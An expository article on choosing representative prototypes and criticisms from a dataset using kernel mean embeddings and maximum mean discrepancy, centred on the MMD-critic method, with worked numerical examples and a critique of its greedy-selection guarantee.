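# Prototype selection by kernel mean embedding: summarising a data distribution with a few weighted examples

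## What does it mean to summarise data with a kernel and a few examples?

Prototype selection means choosing a few real data points, called prototypes, to represent a dataset too large for anyone to read. Kernel mean embedding is one way to make that choice precise. It represents the whole dataset as an average in a space of features, and the prototypes as another average in the same space. The selection is good when the two averages are close together. Statisticians call the distance between them the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. They first used it to test whether two samples came from the same source, and machine-learning researchers later used it to select examples.

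*Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) describes the task through a person who has just received a billion images, too many to look through, and wants to know what the data are like. The average image is a blur that resembles none of them, and a table of statistics helps only a reader who already knows which statistics matter. A handful of actual images avoids both problems if they are well chosen, but a random draw of ten might contain six near-duplicates and miss a whole category.

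Choosing prototypes well requires a way to score any proposed set of them. The kernel approach treats the data and the summary as distributions and scores the summary by the distance between them. The target set, which is the data to be summarised, consists of n points x₁, …, xₙ, each with mass 1/n. The summary consists of m points z₁, …, zₘ from a candidate set (often the target set itself), and zⱼ has weight wⱼ. Every wⱼ is 1/m in an equal-weight summary, while the weights in a weighted summary can differ, so that one prototype may stand for many more data points than another. The distance between the two distributions depends on how we define similarity between individual points.

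### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that takes two data points and returns a number for how similar they are. A common choice for numerical data is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how near two points must be to count as similar.

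Not every similarity score qualifies. A kernel must be symmetric, and for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) must be at least zero. Mathematicians call such a function positive definite. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, a long review of the field, explain what this condition buys. Whenever it holds, there is a feature map φ that sends each data point to a vector in some feature space, with

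$$k(x,y)=\langle \phi(x),\phi(y)\rangle .$$

Their small example maps each point x = (x₁, x₂) to the vector (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). The inner product of the vectors for two points x and y equals the square of the ordinary inner product of x and y, so anyone who needs only inner products can compute that square without building the vectors. This shortcut matters most for the Gaussian kernel, whose feature space has infinitely many dimensions. It also allows the method to be used on graphs, strings and documents, as long as someone can write down a positive definite kernel for them.

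One feature map is available for every kernel. It sends the point x to the function k(x, ·), which returns, for any t, the similarity of t to x. With a Gaussian kernel this is a bell-shaped bump centred on x. Weighted sums of such functions, together with their limits, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of the kernel; its usual symbol is H. The name comes from a property of its inner product:

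$$f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle \quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } H .$$

Evaluating a function at a point is thus the same as taking an inner product with that point's bump.

The norm ‖f‖ in this space roughly measures how large and how rough a function is. If we apply the property above at two points, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms) gives |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(x, ·) − k(y, ·)‖. For a Gaussian kernel, the last factor equals √(2 − 2k(x, y)), so a function of small norm cannot change much between two points with a high similarity score.

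### From single points to a whole dataset

The mean embedding of a distribution is the average of its points in the feature space. For the target set and the summary, the two embeddings are

$$\mu_P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x_i,\cdot),\qquad \mu_S=\sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,k(z_j,\cdot).$$

For a distribution with a continuum of outcomes, an expectation replaces the sum. Each embedding is itself a function. Its value μ_P(t) is the average similarity of t to the data, high in crowded regions and low in empty ones, much like a smoothed histogram. And because inner products pass through sums, what held for single points now holds for averages:

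$$\langle f,\mu_P\rangle=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\quad\text{for every } f \text{ in } H .$$

A single element of H thus determines the average of every function in H over the dataset, which is why the embedding is worth matching.

We can illustrate all of this with the points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 and the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, so that k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The table below shows the kernel matrix, which holds the similarity of every pair. The last column gives each row's average, which is the mean embedding at that point.

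| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 | μ_P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.348 |
| **1** | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.443 |
| **2** | 0.135 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.348 |
| **6** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.321 |
| **7** | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.607 | 1.000 | 0.321 |

The zeros in the matrix are rounded similarities. The largest, between 2 and 6, is about 0.0003, so this kernel effectively divides the data into a group of three and a group of two. Among the data points, the embedding is highest at 1, which has a close neighbour on either side, and lowest at 6 and 7, which have only each other nearby. Its squared norm ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ is the average of all 25 entries in the matrix, about 0.356.

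### The distance between the two averages

The MMD between the data and the summary is the length of the difference between their embeddings, ‖μ_P − μ_S‖. Squaring it gives three inner products:

$$\|\mu_P-\mu_S\|^2=\langle\mu_P,\mu_P\rangle-2\langle\mu_P,\mu_S\rangle+\langle\mu_S,\mu_S\rangle .$$

Now substitute the sums. Since ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x, y), every inner product becomes a sum of kernel values, and the infinite-dimensional feature space drops out of the calculation:

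$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n k(x_i,x_j)-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^m w_j\,k(x_i,z_j)+\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{l=1}^m w_jw_l\,k(z_j,z_l).$$

The first term depends only on the data, so it is the same for every summary. The second term lowers the distance when the prototypes resemble many data points, and the third raises it when the prototypes resemble one another.

On the five points, an equal-weight summary by 1 and 6 has a squared MMD of 0.3564 − 0.7640 + 0.5000 = 0.0924, so its MMD is about 0.304. Replacing 6 with 0 gives 0.3564 − 0.7910 + 0.8033 = 0.3687, an MMD of about 0.607. By the middle term, 0 and 1 are the more typical pair, but their MMD is higher because they are near-duplicates under this kernel and neither represents the group on the right. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, describes the aim of such a selection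 as picking m points that preserve the moments defined by the feature map.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) points out that the three-term formula overestimates the distance between two distributions, on average, when it is computed from random samples of each. The paper's unbiased version leaves out the similarity of each point to itself, and can be negative. Summarising a fixed dataset does not require this correction, because the dataset itself is the target and the three-term formula gives its exact distance from the summary.

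If the summary is meant to represent the wider population, sampling error in the dataset adds a second source of error. A theorem in the review by Muandet and colleagues bounds the distance between the embedding of a set of independent draws and that of the population. With a Gaussian kernel and 10,000 draws, this distance is at most about 0.045 with 95 per cent probability. By the triangle inequality, the summary's distance from the population is then at most its MMD to the dataset plus 0.045, so reducing that MMD far below 0.045 improves the guarantee very little.

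### Which differences the distance can miss

Everything so far holds for any kernel, including some that make poor summaries. Consider the linear kernel on the number line, k(x, y) = xy. Its feature map leaves each point as it is, so the mean embedding is just the ordinary mean, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}=\left|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i-\sum_{j=1}^m w_jz_j\right| .$$

The five points have mean 3.2. A summary with weight 0.7 on the point 2 and 0.3 on the point 6 also has mean 3.2, so its linear MMD is zero. A single artificial point at 3.2 also has zero linear MMD, even though it lies in the middle of the gap in the data. Under the Gaussian kernel, that artificial point has a squared MMD of about 1.116, which is worse than any of the five real points on its own. Their values range from 0.471 for the point 1 to 0.714 for the point 7.

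A richer kernel such as (xy + 1)² retains the second moment as well as the mean, so the single point at 3.2, which has no spread, no longer matches the data. But the data have variance 7.76, and a distribution with half its mass at 3.2 − √7.76 and half at 3.2 + √7.76, roughly 0.41 and 5.99, has the same mean and variance. Its MMD under this kernel is zero, even though its mass is split evenly and the data are split three to two. Gretton and colleagues show more generally that a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that share a mean and a variance but differ in kurtosis, the heaviness of their tails.

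A kernel is characteristic if distinct distributions always have distinct embeddings. The MMD is then zero only when the two distributions are identical, which makes it a true metric. Gaussian kernels are characteristic, and so are Laplace kernels, which use the absolute distance in place of its square. Both depend only on the difference x − y. For such kernels, the squared MMD adds up the squared differences between the two distributions' Fourier transforms, and the kernel determines the weight of each frequency. Gaussian and Laplace kernels give every frequency positive weight, so any difference between the distributions makes the MMD positive.

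This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for choosing prototypes. The Gaussian kernel's weights are positive at every frequency but tiny at high ones, so differences in fine detail add very little to the MMD. And with a characteristic kernel, the MMD cannot reach exactly zero if the summary leaves out any of the dataset's distinct points. In practice, it matters which differences make the MMD large and which leave it small. For applications that do not strictly need unique embeddings, Muandet and colleagues recommend thinking of the kernel as a filter on frequencies.

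### What a small distance guarantees

A distance in an abstract function space would be of little interest if it had no bearing on quantities people compute from data. The link is short to derive. Let f be any function in H. Its average over the data is ⟨f, μ_P⟩, its weighted average over the prototypes is ⟨f, μ_S⟩, and the gap between them is ⟨f, μ_S − μ_P⟩. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

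$$\left|\sum_{j=1}^m w_jf(z_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)\right|\;\le\;\|f\|\cdot\mathrm{MMD}.$$

The error in the average of f is at most the norm of f times the MMD. This bound holds for every f in H, so the prototypes can be chosen before deciding which function to average. The bound cannot be tightened in general, because the two sides are equal when f is proportional to μ_P − μ_S, known as the witness function. The MMD is therefore also the largest difference in averages that any function of norm at most 1 can show, which is why it is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Gretton and colleagues start from this second definition and prove that it agrees with the first.

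The size of the bound depends heavily on f. The earlier summary, which weights 1 and 6 equally, has an MMD of 0.304. Suppose f equals 1 on the right-hand group and 0 on the left. Many functions in H have those values at the five points, and the smallest norm among them is √(yᵀK⁻¹y), where y lists the values and K is the kernel matrix. Here that norm is about 1.12, so the bound is 1.12 × 0.304 ≈ 0.34. The true average is 0.4 and the summary gives 0.5, so the error of 0.1 is well below the bound.

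Suppose a function has values 1, −1 and 1 at the points 0, 1 and 2 in the left-hand group, and equals 0 at 6 and 7. Its norm is at least 3.73. The data average is 0.2 and the summary gives −0.5, so the error is 0.7, which is within the bound of 1.13. The error is this large because one prototype cannot represent three neighbouring points when the function alternates between opposite values at them.

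The norm of f can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two data points lie 0.001 apart and f is 0 at one and 1 at the other. By the inequality for |f(x) − f(y)| above, ‖f‖ must then be at least about 1,000 under the same kernel, so an MMD of 0.05 gives no useful guarantee about the average of f. In practice, people rarely know the norm of the function they care about, so the MMD is better for comparing summaries than for certifying the accuracy of a particular average.

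### From comparing samples to choosing examples

The MMD came out of hypothesis testing. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, a 2006 conference paper by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, addresses the question of whether two samples come from the same distribution. A biologist faces this question before pooling gene-activity measurements from two sources, as does a database engineer who has to merge two databases without knowing which columns correspond. The test looks for a smooth function that is large on one sample and small on the other, and uses the gap between its two averages as evidence that the distributions differ. The class of allowed functions must be rich enough to reveal real differences, but restricted enough that the gap can be estimated reliably from a finite sample. Functions of norm at most 1 in a suitable RKHS meet both requirements. Comparing distributions by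 the largest gap over a class of functions is a much older idea, which Gretton and colleagues trace to work by Fortet and Mourier in 1953. The MMD is still used for testing, for example in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026).

In *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* (2015), Lloyd and Ghahramani used the test to check fitted statistical models. They replaced one of the two samples with data simulated from the model, so that a large MMD became a sign that the model misrepresents its own training data. One example used Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements for determining the speed of light, which include two extreme outliers. When they fitted a normal distribution and drew 1,000 points from it, the test rejected the model with a p-value below 0.001, because the outliers had widened the fitted curve and left too little mass in the centre. When they refitted the curve without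 the outliers, the p-value rose to about 0.5, even though the new model explained those two measurements very badly. Two points in 66 carry only about 3 per cent of the mass, so misrepresenting them barely changes the MMD. For the same reason, a summary chosen by MMD can leave out rare cases.

In both uses the two samples were fixed and the MMD measured the gap between them. To choose examples, we hold one sample fixed and search for the other. Muandet and colleagues describe a 2014 method by Cruz Cortés and Scott that does something close to this to save computation. It replaces the full average of a dataset's features with a sparse combination of a few of its points, so that algorithms that evaluate the average repeatedly run faster. Kim and colleagues later chose points for people to look at. Their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes that reduce the MMD to the dataset, then shows some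 of the points the prototypes represent badly.

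## How does MMD-critic choose its prototypes?

MMD-critic selects its prototypes one at a time. At each step it scores every remaining data point by how closely the prototypes would match the dataset if that point were added, then adds the best one. All prototypes have equal weight, and the user sets their number in advance. Checking every possible set would be infeasible even for a small dataset. With 1,000 points, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten, whereas choosing ten points one at a time means scoring fewer than 10,000 sets. The drawback is that the method never removes a point it has chosen.

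### Relevance and redundancy

Kim and colleagues restate the task as a maximisation. They subtract the squared MMD from ‖μ_P‖², which is the same for every summary, and look for the prototypes that make the result largest:

$$J(S)=\|\mu_P\|^2-\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac2m\sum_{j=1}^m \mu_P(z_j)-\frac1{m^2}\sum_{j=1}^m\sum_{l=1}^m k(z_j,z_l).$$

Here S is the set of prototypes z₁, …, zₘ. The first part measures their relevance to the data, and the second measures their redundancy, which is the average similarity over all pairs of prototypes, including each prototype paired with itself. On the five points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7 from the earlier example, choosing by relevance alone would select 0, 1 and 2 before 6 or 7.

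Under a Gaussian kernel, each prototype has similarity 1 to itself, so the redundancy of m prototypes is at least 1/m. One prototype has a redundancy of 1, two distant prototypes have about 1/2, and ten have at least 1/10. Kim and colleagues set J to zero for the empty set. Both this convention and the 1/m minimum matter for the method's guarantee.

### The greedy search

The selection runs as follows.

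1. For every data point u, compute μ_P(u), the average of its row in the kernel matrix. Start with no prototypes.
2. For every u that is not yet a prototype, compute 2μ_P(u) − [2s(u) + k(u, u)]/(m + 1), where m is the number of prototypes so far and s(u) is the total similarity of u to them.
3. Make the point with the highest score a prototype, and add its similarity to each remaining point u to that point's running total s(u).
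4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the summary has the required size.

The score in step 2 ranks the candidates as J would, because it drops only the terms that are the same for every candidate. *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) gives the same rule in a more general form, with a running sum like s(u) and a preset sequence of step sizes. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on produce equal weights. That version can select a point more than once, which MMD-critic does not allow.

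Most of the computation is in step 1, which needs about n² kernel values. After that, adding each prototype requires its similarity to all n points and a few operations per candidate, so selecting m prototypes takes time proportional to n² + nm. A dataset of a million points would need a trillion kernel values before the first prototype could be chosen. *ProtoBandit* (2022) identifies the use of the whole target set at every greedy step as a bottleneck in MMD-critic and closely related methods.

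The table below shows a run on the five points, again with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1. Each entry is the value of J after adding the column's point to the prototypes listed on the left.

| Prototypes so far | add 0 | add 1 | add 2 | add 6 | add 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.303 | **−0.115** | −0.303 | −0.357 | −0.357 |
| 1 | −0.012 | – | −0.012 | **0.264** | 0.264 |
| 1, 6 | **0.273** | – | 0.273 | – | 0.255 |
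| 0, 1, 6 | – | – | 0.312 | – | **0.315** |

MMD-critic first chooses 1, the most typical point. It then chooses 6, which scores less than 0.0001 higher than 7 because it lies slightly closer to the left-hand group. Points 1 and 6 are the pair from the earlier example, with a squared MMD of about 0.092, and no other pair has a lower value. The third choice is 0, ahead of 2 by an even smaller margin, and it raises J only to 0.273.

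The best set of three is {0, 2, 7}, with J ≈ 0.315, and it shares no points with the best pair. A single prototype represents the left-hand group best at its middle, but two represent it better at its ends, and the greedy search has already chosen the middle point. Because greedy search keeps every point it has chosen, it can find the best summary at one size and miss it at the next, where the best summary need not contain the previous one. Here the squared MMD of the greedy triple is about 0.083, twice the 0.041 of the best triple. Even a fourth prototype only brings the greedy summary level with the best triple.

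Because the prototype sets are nested, the order of selection also ranks the prototypes, and a reader who wants more detail can add prototypes without losing those already studied.

### When greedy selection comes with a guarantee

Kim and colleagues do not rely on the search working well by luck. They appeal to a classical theorem, which Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher published in 1978, about functions that assign a number to every subset of a collection. The theorem applies to a function F with three properties:

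- F is normalised: F(∅) = 0.
- F is monotone: adding an item never lowers its value.
- F is submodular: whenever A is contained in B and u lies outside B, F(A ∪ {u}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {u}) − F(B).

Submodularity is a precise form of diminishing returns. A simple example is the number of data points within a fixed distance of at least one prototype. A new prototype adds only the points that earlier ones have not covered, so the more prototypes there are already, the less it can add.

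For such functions, greedy selection of m items achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the highest value any m items can achieve. To see why, let S* be the best set of m items and Sₜ the greedy set after t steps. By monotonicity, adding all of S* to Sₜ gives a value of at least F(S*). By submodularity, the total gain is at most the sum of the gains that the m members of S* would each bring to Sₜ separately. None of these exceeds the gain from the greedy choice, so each greedy step closes at least 1/m of the gap between F(Sₜ) and F(S*). The gap starts at F(S*), because F(∅) = 0, and after m steps at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of it remains, which is less than 1/e.

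Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction for every function of this kind. The 63 per cent is a worst-case bound, and greedy selection often does much better.

### What the kernel matrix has to satisfy

J does not have these properties for every kernel. Kim and colleagues give four conditions on the kernel matrix of n data points which, according to their theorem, make J monotone and submodular:

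- No entry is negative.
- All the diagonal entries have the same positive value k*.
- In each row, the off-diagonal entries add up to less than k*.
- No off-diagonal entry exceeds k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

A Gaussian kernel always meets the first two conditions. It also meets the others if the data points are distinct and the bandwidth is small enough, since every off-diagonal entry then shrinks towards zero.

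The cube in the last condition comes from comparing the kernel matrix with the identity matrix, in which each point resembles only itself. J is then easy to compute. Every point has μ_P = 1/n, and m prototypes have redundancy 1/m, so

$$J(S)=\frac2n-\frac1m .$$

Going from m prototypes to m + 1 raises J by 1/(m(m + 1)). The next gain is smaller by 2/(m(m + 1)(m + 2)), or roughly 2/m³ when m is large, so the gains shrink only slightly at each step. In a real kernel matrix the off-diagonal entries also affect the gains, but the last condition keeps their effect too small to reverse the decline, even when m is close to n.

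For n = 1,000, the limit is about one billionth of k*, so with a Gaussian kernel every two data points must be at least 6.4 bandwidths apart. Kim and colleagues' general theorem allows a looser limit when the sets involved are small. For ten prototypes, the greedy argument involves sets of up to about 20 points (the greedy set together with the best one). The limit then rises to about 1/9,700 of k*, which still requires every pair to be more than four bandwidths apart.

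At such bandwidths the kernel treats no two points as similar, so it gives almost no information about which points are representative. The conditions therefore guarantee diminishing returns by making the choice of prototypes almost irrelevant. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 points satisfies the one-in-a-billion condition with k* = 1. Every set of ten then has J ≈ 0.002 − 0.1 = −0.098, and the best and worst sets differ by less than about three billionths. Greedy selection and drawing ten points at random are both nearly optimal here.

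### The problem at the empty set

The guarantee also runs into trouble at its starting point. By the third condition, each row of the kernel matrix sums to less than 2k*, so μ_P(x) is below 2k*/n at every data point. A single prototype x therefore has

$$J(\{x\})=2\mu_P(x)-k^*<\left(\frac4n-1\right)k^* ,$$

which is negative if the dataset has more than four points. But J(∅) = 0, so the first prototype lowers the objective, and J is not monotone. Nor is it submodular, because the first gain is close to −k* in a large dataset while the second is close to +k*/2. With the empty set included, the theorem is false as stated for any dataset of more than four points.

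This matters because the greedy argument starts from the empty set. In the example of 1,000 points, the best value for ten prototypes is −0.098, and 63 per cent of that is about −0.062, which is higher than any set of ten can reach. If the empty set is allowed, the best value is zero, and the greedy set of ten falls short of that too.

For sets with at least one member the four conditions do make J monotone and submodular, and there is a way to repair the guarantee. Give the empty set the value −1.5k* instead of zero, then add 1.5k* to J throughout. The shifted function is normalised, monotone and submodular, so the classical theorem applies to it. Translated back to J, with k* = 1, the result is

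$$J(\text{greedy})\ge 0.63\,J(\text{best})-0.55 .$$

In the example, the right-hand side is about −0.61, and every possible set of ten points scores −0.098, which is higher. The repaired statement is true, but any other way of choosing ten points would satisfy it as well as greedy selection does.

The single-point scores in the earlier table have the same cause. An empty summary has a squared MMD of 0.356 to the five points, while the best single prototype has 0.471. An equal-weight summary with one prototype must put all its mass on that point, which can be further from the data, in the kernel's feature space, than having no mass at all. An empty summary is of no use in practice, so the algorithm takes the best single point anyway and continues.

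### What happens with ordinary kernels

With a bandwidth of 1, the kernel matrix of the five points is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. Its largest off-diagonal entry is 0.607, while the limit for n = 5 is 1/162, or about 0.006. The bandwidth would have to be below about 0.31 to meet that limit.

The table contains violations of monotonicity and diminishing returns that don't involve the empty set. Adding 7 to {1, 6} lowers J from 0.264 to 0.255, so J is not monotone. Adding 7 to the larger set {0, 1, 6} raises J from 0.273 to 0.315, but under diminishing returns it could not increase J more than adding 7 to {1, 6} does.

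Equal weighting causes this. *SPOT* (2021) describes MMD-critic as a search over weights in which every non-zero weight has the same fixed value, one divided by the number of prototypes. Adding a prototype therefore reduces the weight of all the others. The right-hand group has 40 per cent of the data. Adding 7 to {1, 6} raises that group's share of the summary from a half to two thirds, which is much too high. Adding 7 to {0, 1, 6} raises the share from a third to a half, which is about as close to 40 per cent as before, and gives the group a second representative.

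In slides for a talk on the method, Kim and colleagues reduce the conditions to the third one listed above, that the kernel matrix be diagonally dominant. That condition alone is not enough, because with a bandwidth of 0.79 the matrix for the five points is diagonally dominant, yet adding 7 to {1, 6} raises J by 0.037 and adding it to the larger set {0, 1, 6} raises J by more, 0.055.

The same difficulty arises with other distances. In *UniPROT*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) select equal-weight prototypes by optimal transport distance, the least cost of moving the prototypes' mass onto the data. They show that equal weights give the objective something closer to increasing returns. They therefore give each prototype one full unit of mass and let part of the target's mass go unmatched until the summary is complete. Adding a prototype then doesn't reduce the mass of the earlier ones,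 and the 63 per cent guarantee holds for the resulting selection. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi used the MMD in *ProtoDash* (2017) but let the weights vary, and proved a weaker property that holds for any positive definite kernel matrix.

Kim and colleagues leave weaker conditions on the kernel matrix to future work. The algorithm needs only kernel values, so it can run with any kernel, even one that no theorem covers. With the bandwidths people use in practice, though, the greedy search is a heuristic, and its quality has to be tested by experiment.

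The greedy selection can be compared with the exact optimum where that can be found. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) recommends such comparisons on small instances for heuristics in general. On the five points, the greedy triple reaches 87 per cent of the best possible J, well above 63 per cent, but its squared MMD is double the minimum. Because J includes the constant ‖μ_P‖², a selection can reach a high fraction of the best J even when its MMD is well above the minimum. Even if the 63 per cent guarantee held for these points, it would ensure only that the squared MMD of three prototypes was at most 0.157, and two prototypes already achieve 0.092. Analyses that bound the MMD directly as prototypes are added are more useful for judging accuracy.

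It is often easy to improve a greedy summary afterwards. PAM, a standard algorithm for the related K-medoids problem, first builds a set greedily and then looks for swaps between chosen and unchosen points that improve it. In the greedy triple {0, 1, 6}, swapping 1 for 2 raises J from 0.273 to 0.315, which removes almost all of the shortfall. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification*, which uses MMD objectives to summarise groups of news articles, reports that gradient-based optimisation can also improve on greedy solutions. It attributes the success of gradient methods to the small number of prototypes such summaries need.

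### The test on handwritten digits

Kim and colleagues tested the selection on the USPS dataset of handwritten digits from American postal codes. It has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, each 16 by 16 pixels in greyscale. With this many training images, the theorem would require every pair to be at least 7.3 bandwidths apart, so the evidence for the method here has to come from the experiment alone.

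The test uses the prototypes as a classifier. The method selects m labelled training images, and the classifier gives each test image the label of the nearest prototype. With a Gaussian kernel, the nearest prototype in the feature space is also the nearest in pixel space. The error rate depends only on which images the method selected, and is low when they cover the different ways of writing each digit.

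The two baselines were K-medoids and a method that Kim and colleagues label PS. K-medoids chooses data points to minimise the total distance from each point in the dataset to its nearest chosen point. PS comes from *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (Bien and Tibshirani, 2011), which starts from three requirements: every training example should have a prototype of its own class within a distance ε, no example should have a prototype of another class within that distance, and there should be as few prototypes as possible.

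Bien and Tibshirani turn these requirements into a version of the set-cover problem, the problem of finding the smallest number of sets that together contain every item. Each possible prototype covers the ball of radius ε around it. The objective to minimise is the number of uncovered examples, plus the number of times a ball covers an example of the wrong class, plus a small penalty for each prototype, usually 1/n, which mainly breaks ties. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Their preferred algorithm is greedy here too. It repeatedly adds the prototype with the best balance of newly covered examples against wrongly covered ones, and stops when no addition helps. The user chooses ε, which determines the number of prototypes.

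In the comparison, Kim and colleagues ran MMD-critic with two kernels. The global kernel is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, so selection with it doesn't use the labels. The local kernel equals the global kernel for two images of the same digit and zero for images of different digits, so selection with it does use them. The local kernel can't be used to classify test images, because computing it requires each image's true label. A test image would have zero similarity to every prototype of another digit, so its nearest prototype would always have the right label. A reviewer raised this point, and the final paper explains that the test images were compared with the prototypes using the global kernel in both cases.

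Kim and colleagues tried summaries of up to about 4,000 prototypes and plotted the test error on a scale from 4 to 18 per cent. They describe the results as comparable to the baselines or better. The global kernel did slightly better than the local one, and the error fell especially fast over the first prototypes. Another reviewer instead credited the local kernel with beating the baselines, mainly below 1,000 prototypes. The final paper is the better authority here, and its result is more interesting because a selection that ignored the labels did at least as well as one that used them.

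In both accounts, the advantage is greatest for small summaries, but small here is relative to the size of the training set. A thousand prototypes are about 14 per cent of it, and few people would look through that many images. The experiment is better evidence that MMD-critic compresses a dataset efficiently than that its first ten or twenty prototypes are the right ones to show a reader.

A third reviewer objected that the prototype selection was not fundamentally different from many earlier distance-based methods. The error curves can't settle this, because very different selections can give similar error rates, as Bien and Tibshirani's own results on the same digits show. Using a distance that discounts changes such as the thickness and slant of the strokes, their best summary kept 3,372 images and misclassified 2.49 per cent of the test set, compared with 3.09 per cent using all 7,291.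 It included 661 of the 731 training images of the digit 2 but only seven of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, because people write a 1 in much the same way and a few prototypes cover nearly all the examples.

MMD-critic weights its prototypes equally, so it has to match how common each digit is through the number of prototypes it chooses. The digit 1 makes up about 14 per cent of the training images and forms a tight cluster, so it needs roughly 14 per cent of the prototypes if the mean embeddings of the prototypes and the data are to agree there, even if the additional prototypes look almost alike. Set cover instead gives more prototypes to the digits that vary most.

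## What are criticisms, and are they just outliers?

Prototypes show what is common in a dataset, so a reader who sees only prototypes has to guess what they leave out. In their talk on MMD-critic, Kim and colleagues argue that people guess badly. People often make complex decisions by reasoning from past cases, as firefighters do, so examples suit the way they think. But people also over-generalise from typical examples. Three prototypes of a dog breed might all show a brown and white dog sitting on grass. A reader who saw only these would not know that the dataset also has dogs of that breed running or wearing hats.

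MMD-critic therefore adds a second set of real data points, called criticisms, from regions that the prototypes represent badly. The talk cites work linking over-generalisation to evolutionary theory, which makes the motivation plausible. Experiments with users are needed to test whether criticisms correct over-generalisation.

Kim and colleagues describe prototypes as the majorities in the data and criticisms as the minorities. A minority can be a group of fifty similar images or a single corrupted file, and a reader would want to treat these very differently.

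### Where the data and the prototypes differ

MMD-critic looks for badly represented places with the witness function, which is the difference between the two mean embeddings at a point x:

$$f(x)=\mu_P(x)-\mu_S(x).$$

This is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. If it is positive, the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and if it is negative, they over-represent it. The further the value is from zero, the worse the mismatch.

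Here are the values for the points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 1 and 6 as prototypes and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1.

| Point | μ_P | μ_S | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.348 | 0.303 | 0.045 |
| 1 (prototype) | 0.443 | 0.500 | −0.057 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.303 | 0.045 |
| 6 (prototype) | 0.321 | 0.500 | −0.179 |
| 7 | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.018 |

The witness function is negative at both prototypes, because the summary puts half its mass on each one while the data's mass is spread over several spots. The witness function also breaks the MMD down by location. Its average is −0.026 over the five data points and −0.118 over the two prototypes. The difference, 0.092, is the squared MMD of this summary.

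Kim and colleagues took the idea from Lloyd and Ghahramani's work on model criticism, which also used the witness function to find where neural networks trained to generate handwritten digits went wrong. For each digit, they looked separately at the images a network produced too often and too rarely. One type of network made consistent mistakes, such as generating a 0 when it should have generated a 7. A deeper network mostly avoided these, but the 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s it produced too often had strokes that faded in and out. MMD-critic uses the prototypes as a very crude model of the data, and its criticisms are data points where that model fails.

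### How the method scores a set of criticisms

Choosing the points with the most extreme witness values would produce near-duplicates, since close neighbours have similar values. Kim and colleagues therefore add a term for diversity. They look for the set C, of at most a chosen number of points and containing no prototypes, that maximises

$$\sum_{x\in C}|f(x)|+\log\det K_C ,$$

where K_C is the matrix of similarities among the criticisms. With a Gaussian kernel, its determinant is 1 when the criticisms have no similarity to one another and 0 when two of them coincide. The logarithm is therefore at most zero, and it falls without limit as two criticisms approach each other. For two points with similarity s, it equals log(1 − s²).

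The method again adds points greedily. Each new criticism multiplies the determinant by the squared distance, in the feature space, from its feature vector to the nearest linear combination of the earlier criticisms' vectors. Adding criticisms never increases that distance, so the diversity term has diminishing returns. The witness term adds a fixed amount for each point, so the whole objective is submodular. But the objective is not monotone, because adding a point too similar to an earlier criticism lowers it. The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection requires both properties, so it doesn't apply here.

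Of the five points, the candidates for criticisms are 0, 2 and 7. The determinant for a single criticism is 1, so the first choice depends only on the witness term, which is about 0.0001 higher for point 0 than for point 2. For the second choice, point 2 has a witness value of 0.045, minus a penalty of 0.018 for its similarity of 0.135 to point 0, which leaves 0.027. Point 7 has a witness value of 0.018 and no penalty, because it has no measurable similarity to point 0. MMD-critic therefore chooses point 2 second and point 7 last.

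The witness term only narrowly decides that second choice. Two points one bandwidth apart have a similarity of 0.607, and choosing both incurs a penalty of 0.459, ten times the highest witness value available. Any similarity above about 0.21 to an earlier criticism would cancel a witness value of 0.045. In larger datasets, witness values are often smaller still, while the penalty for similarity stays the same. After the first criticism is chosen, the diversity term therefore rules out most candidates, and the witness term ranks the rest.

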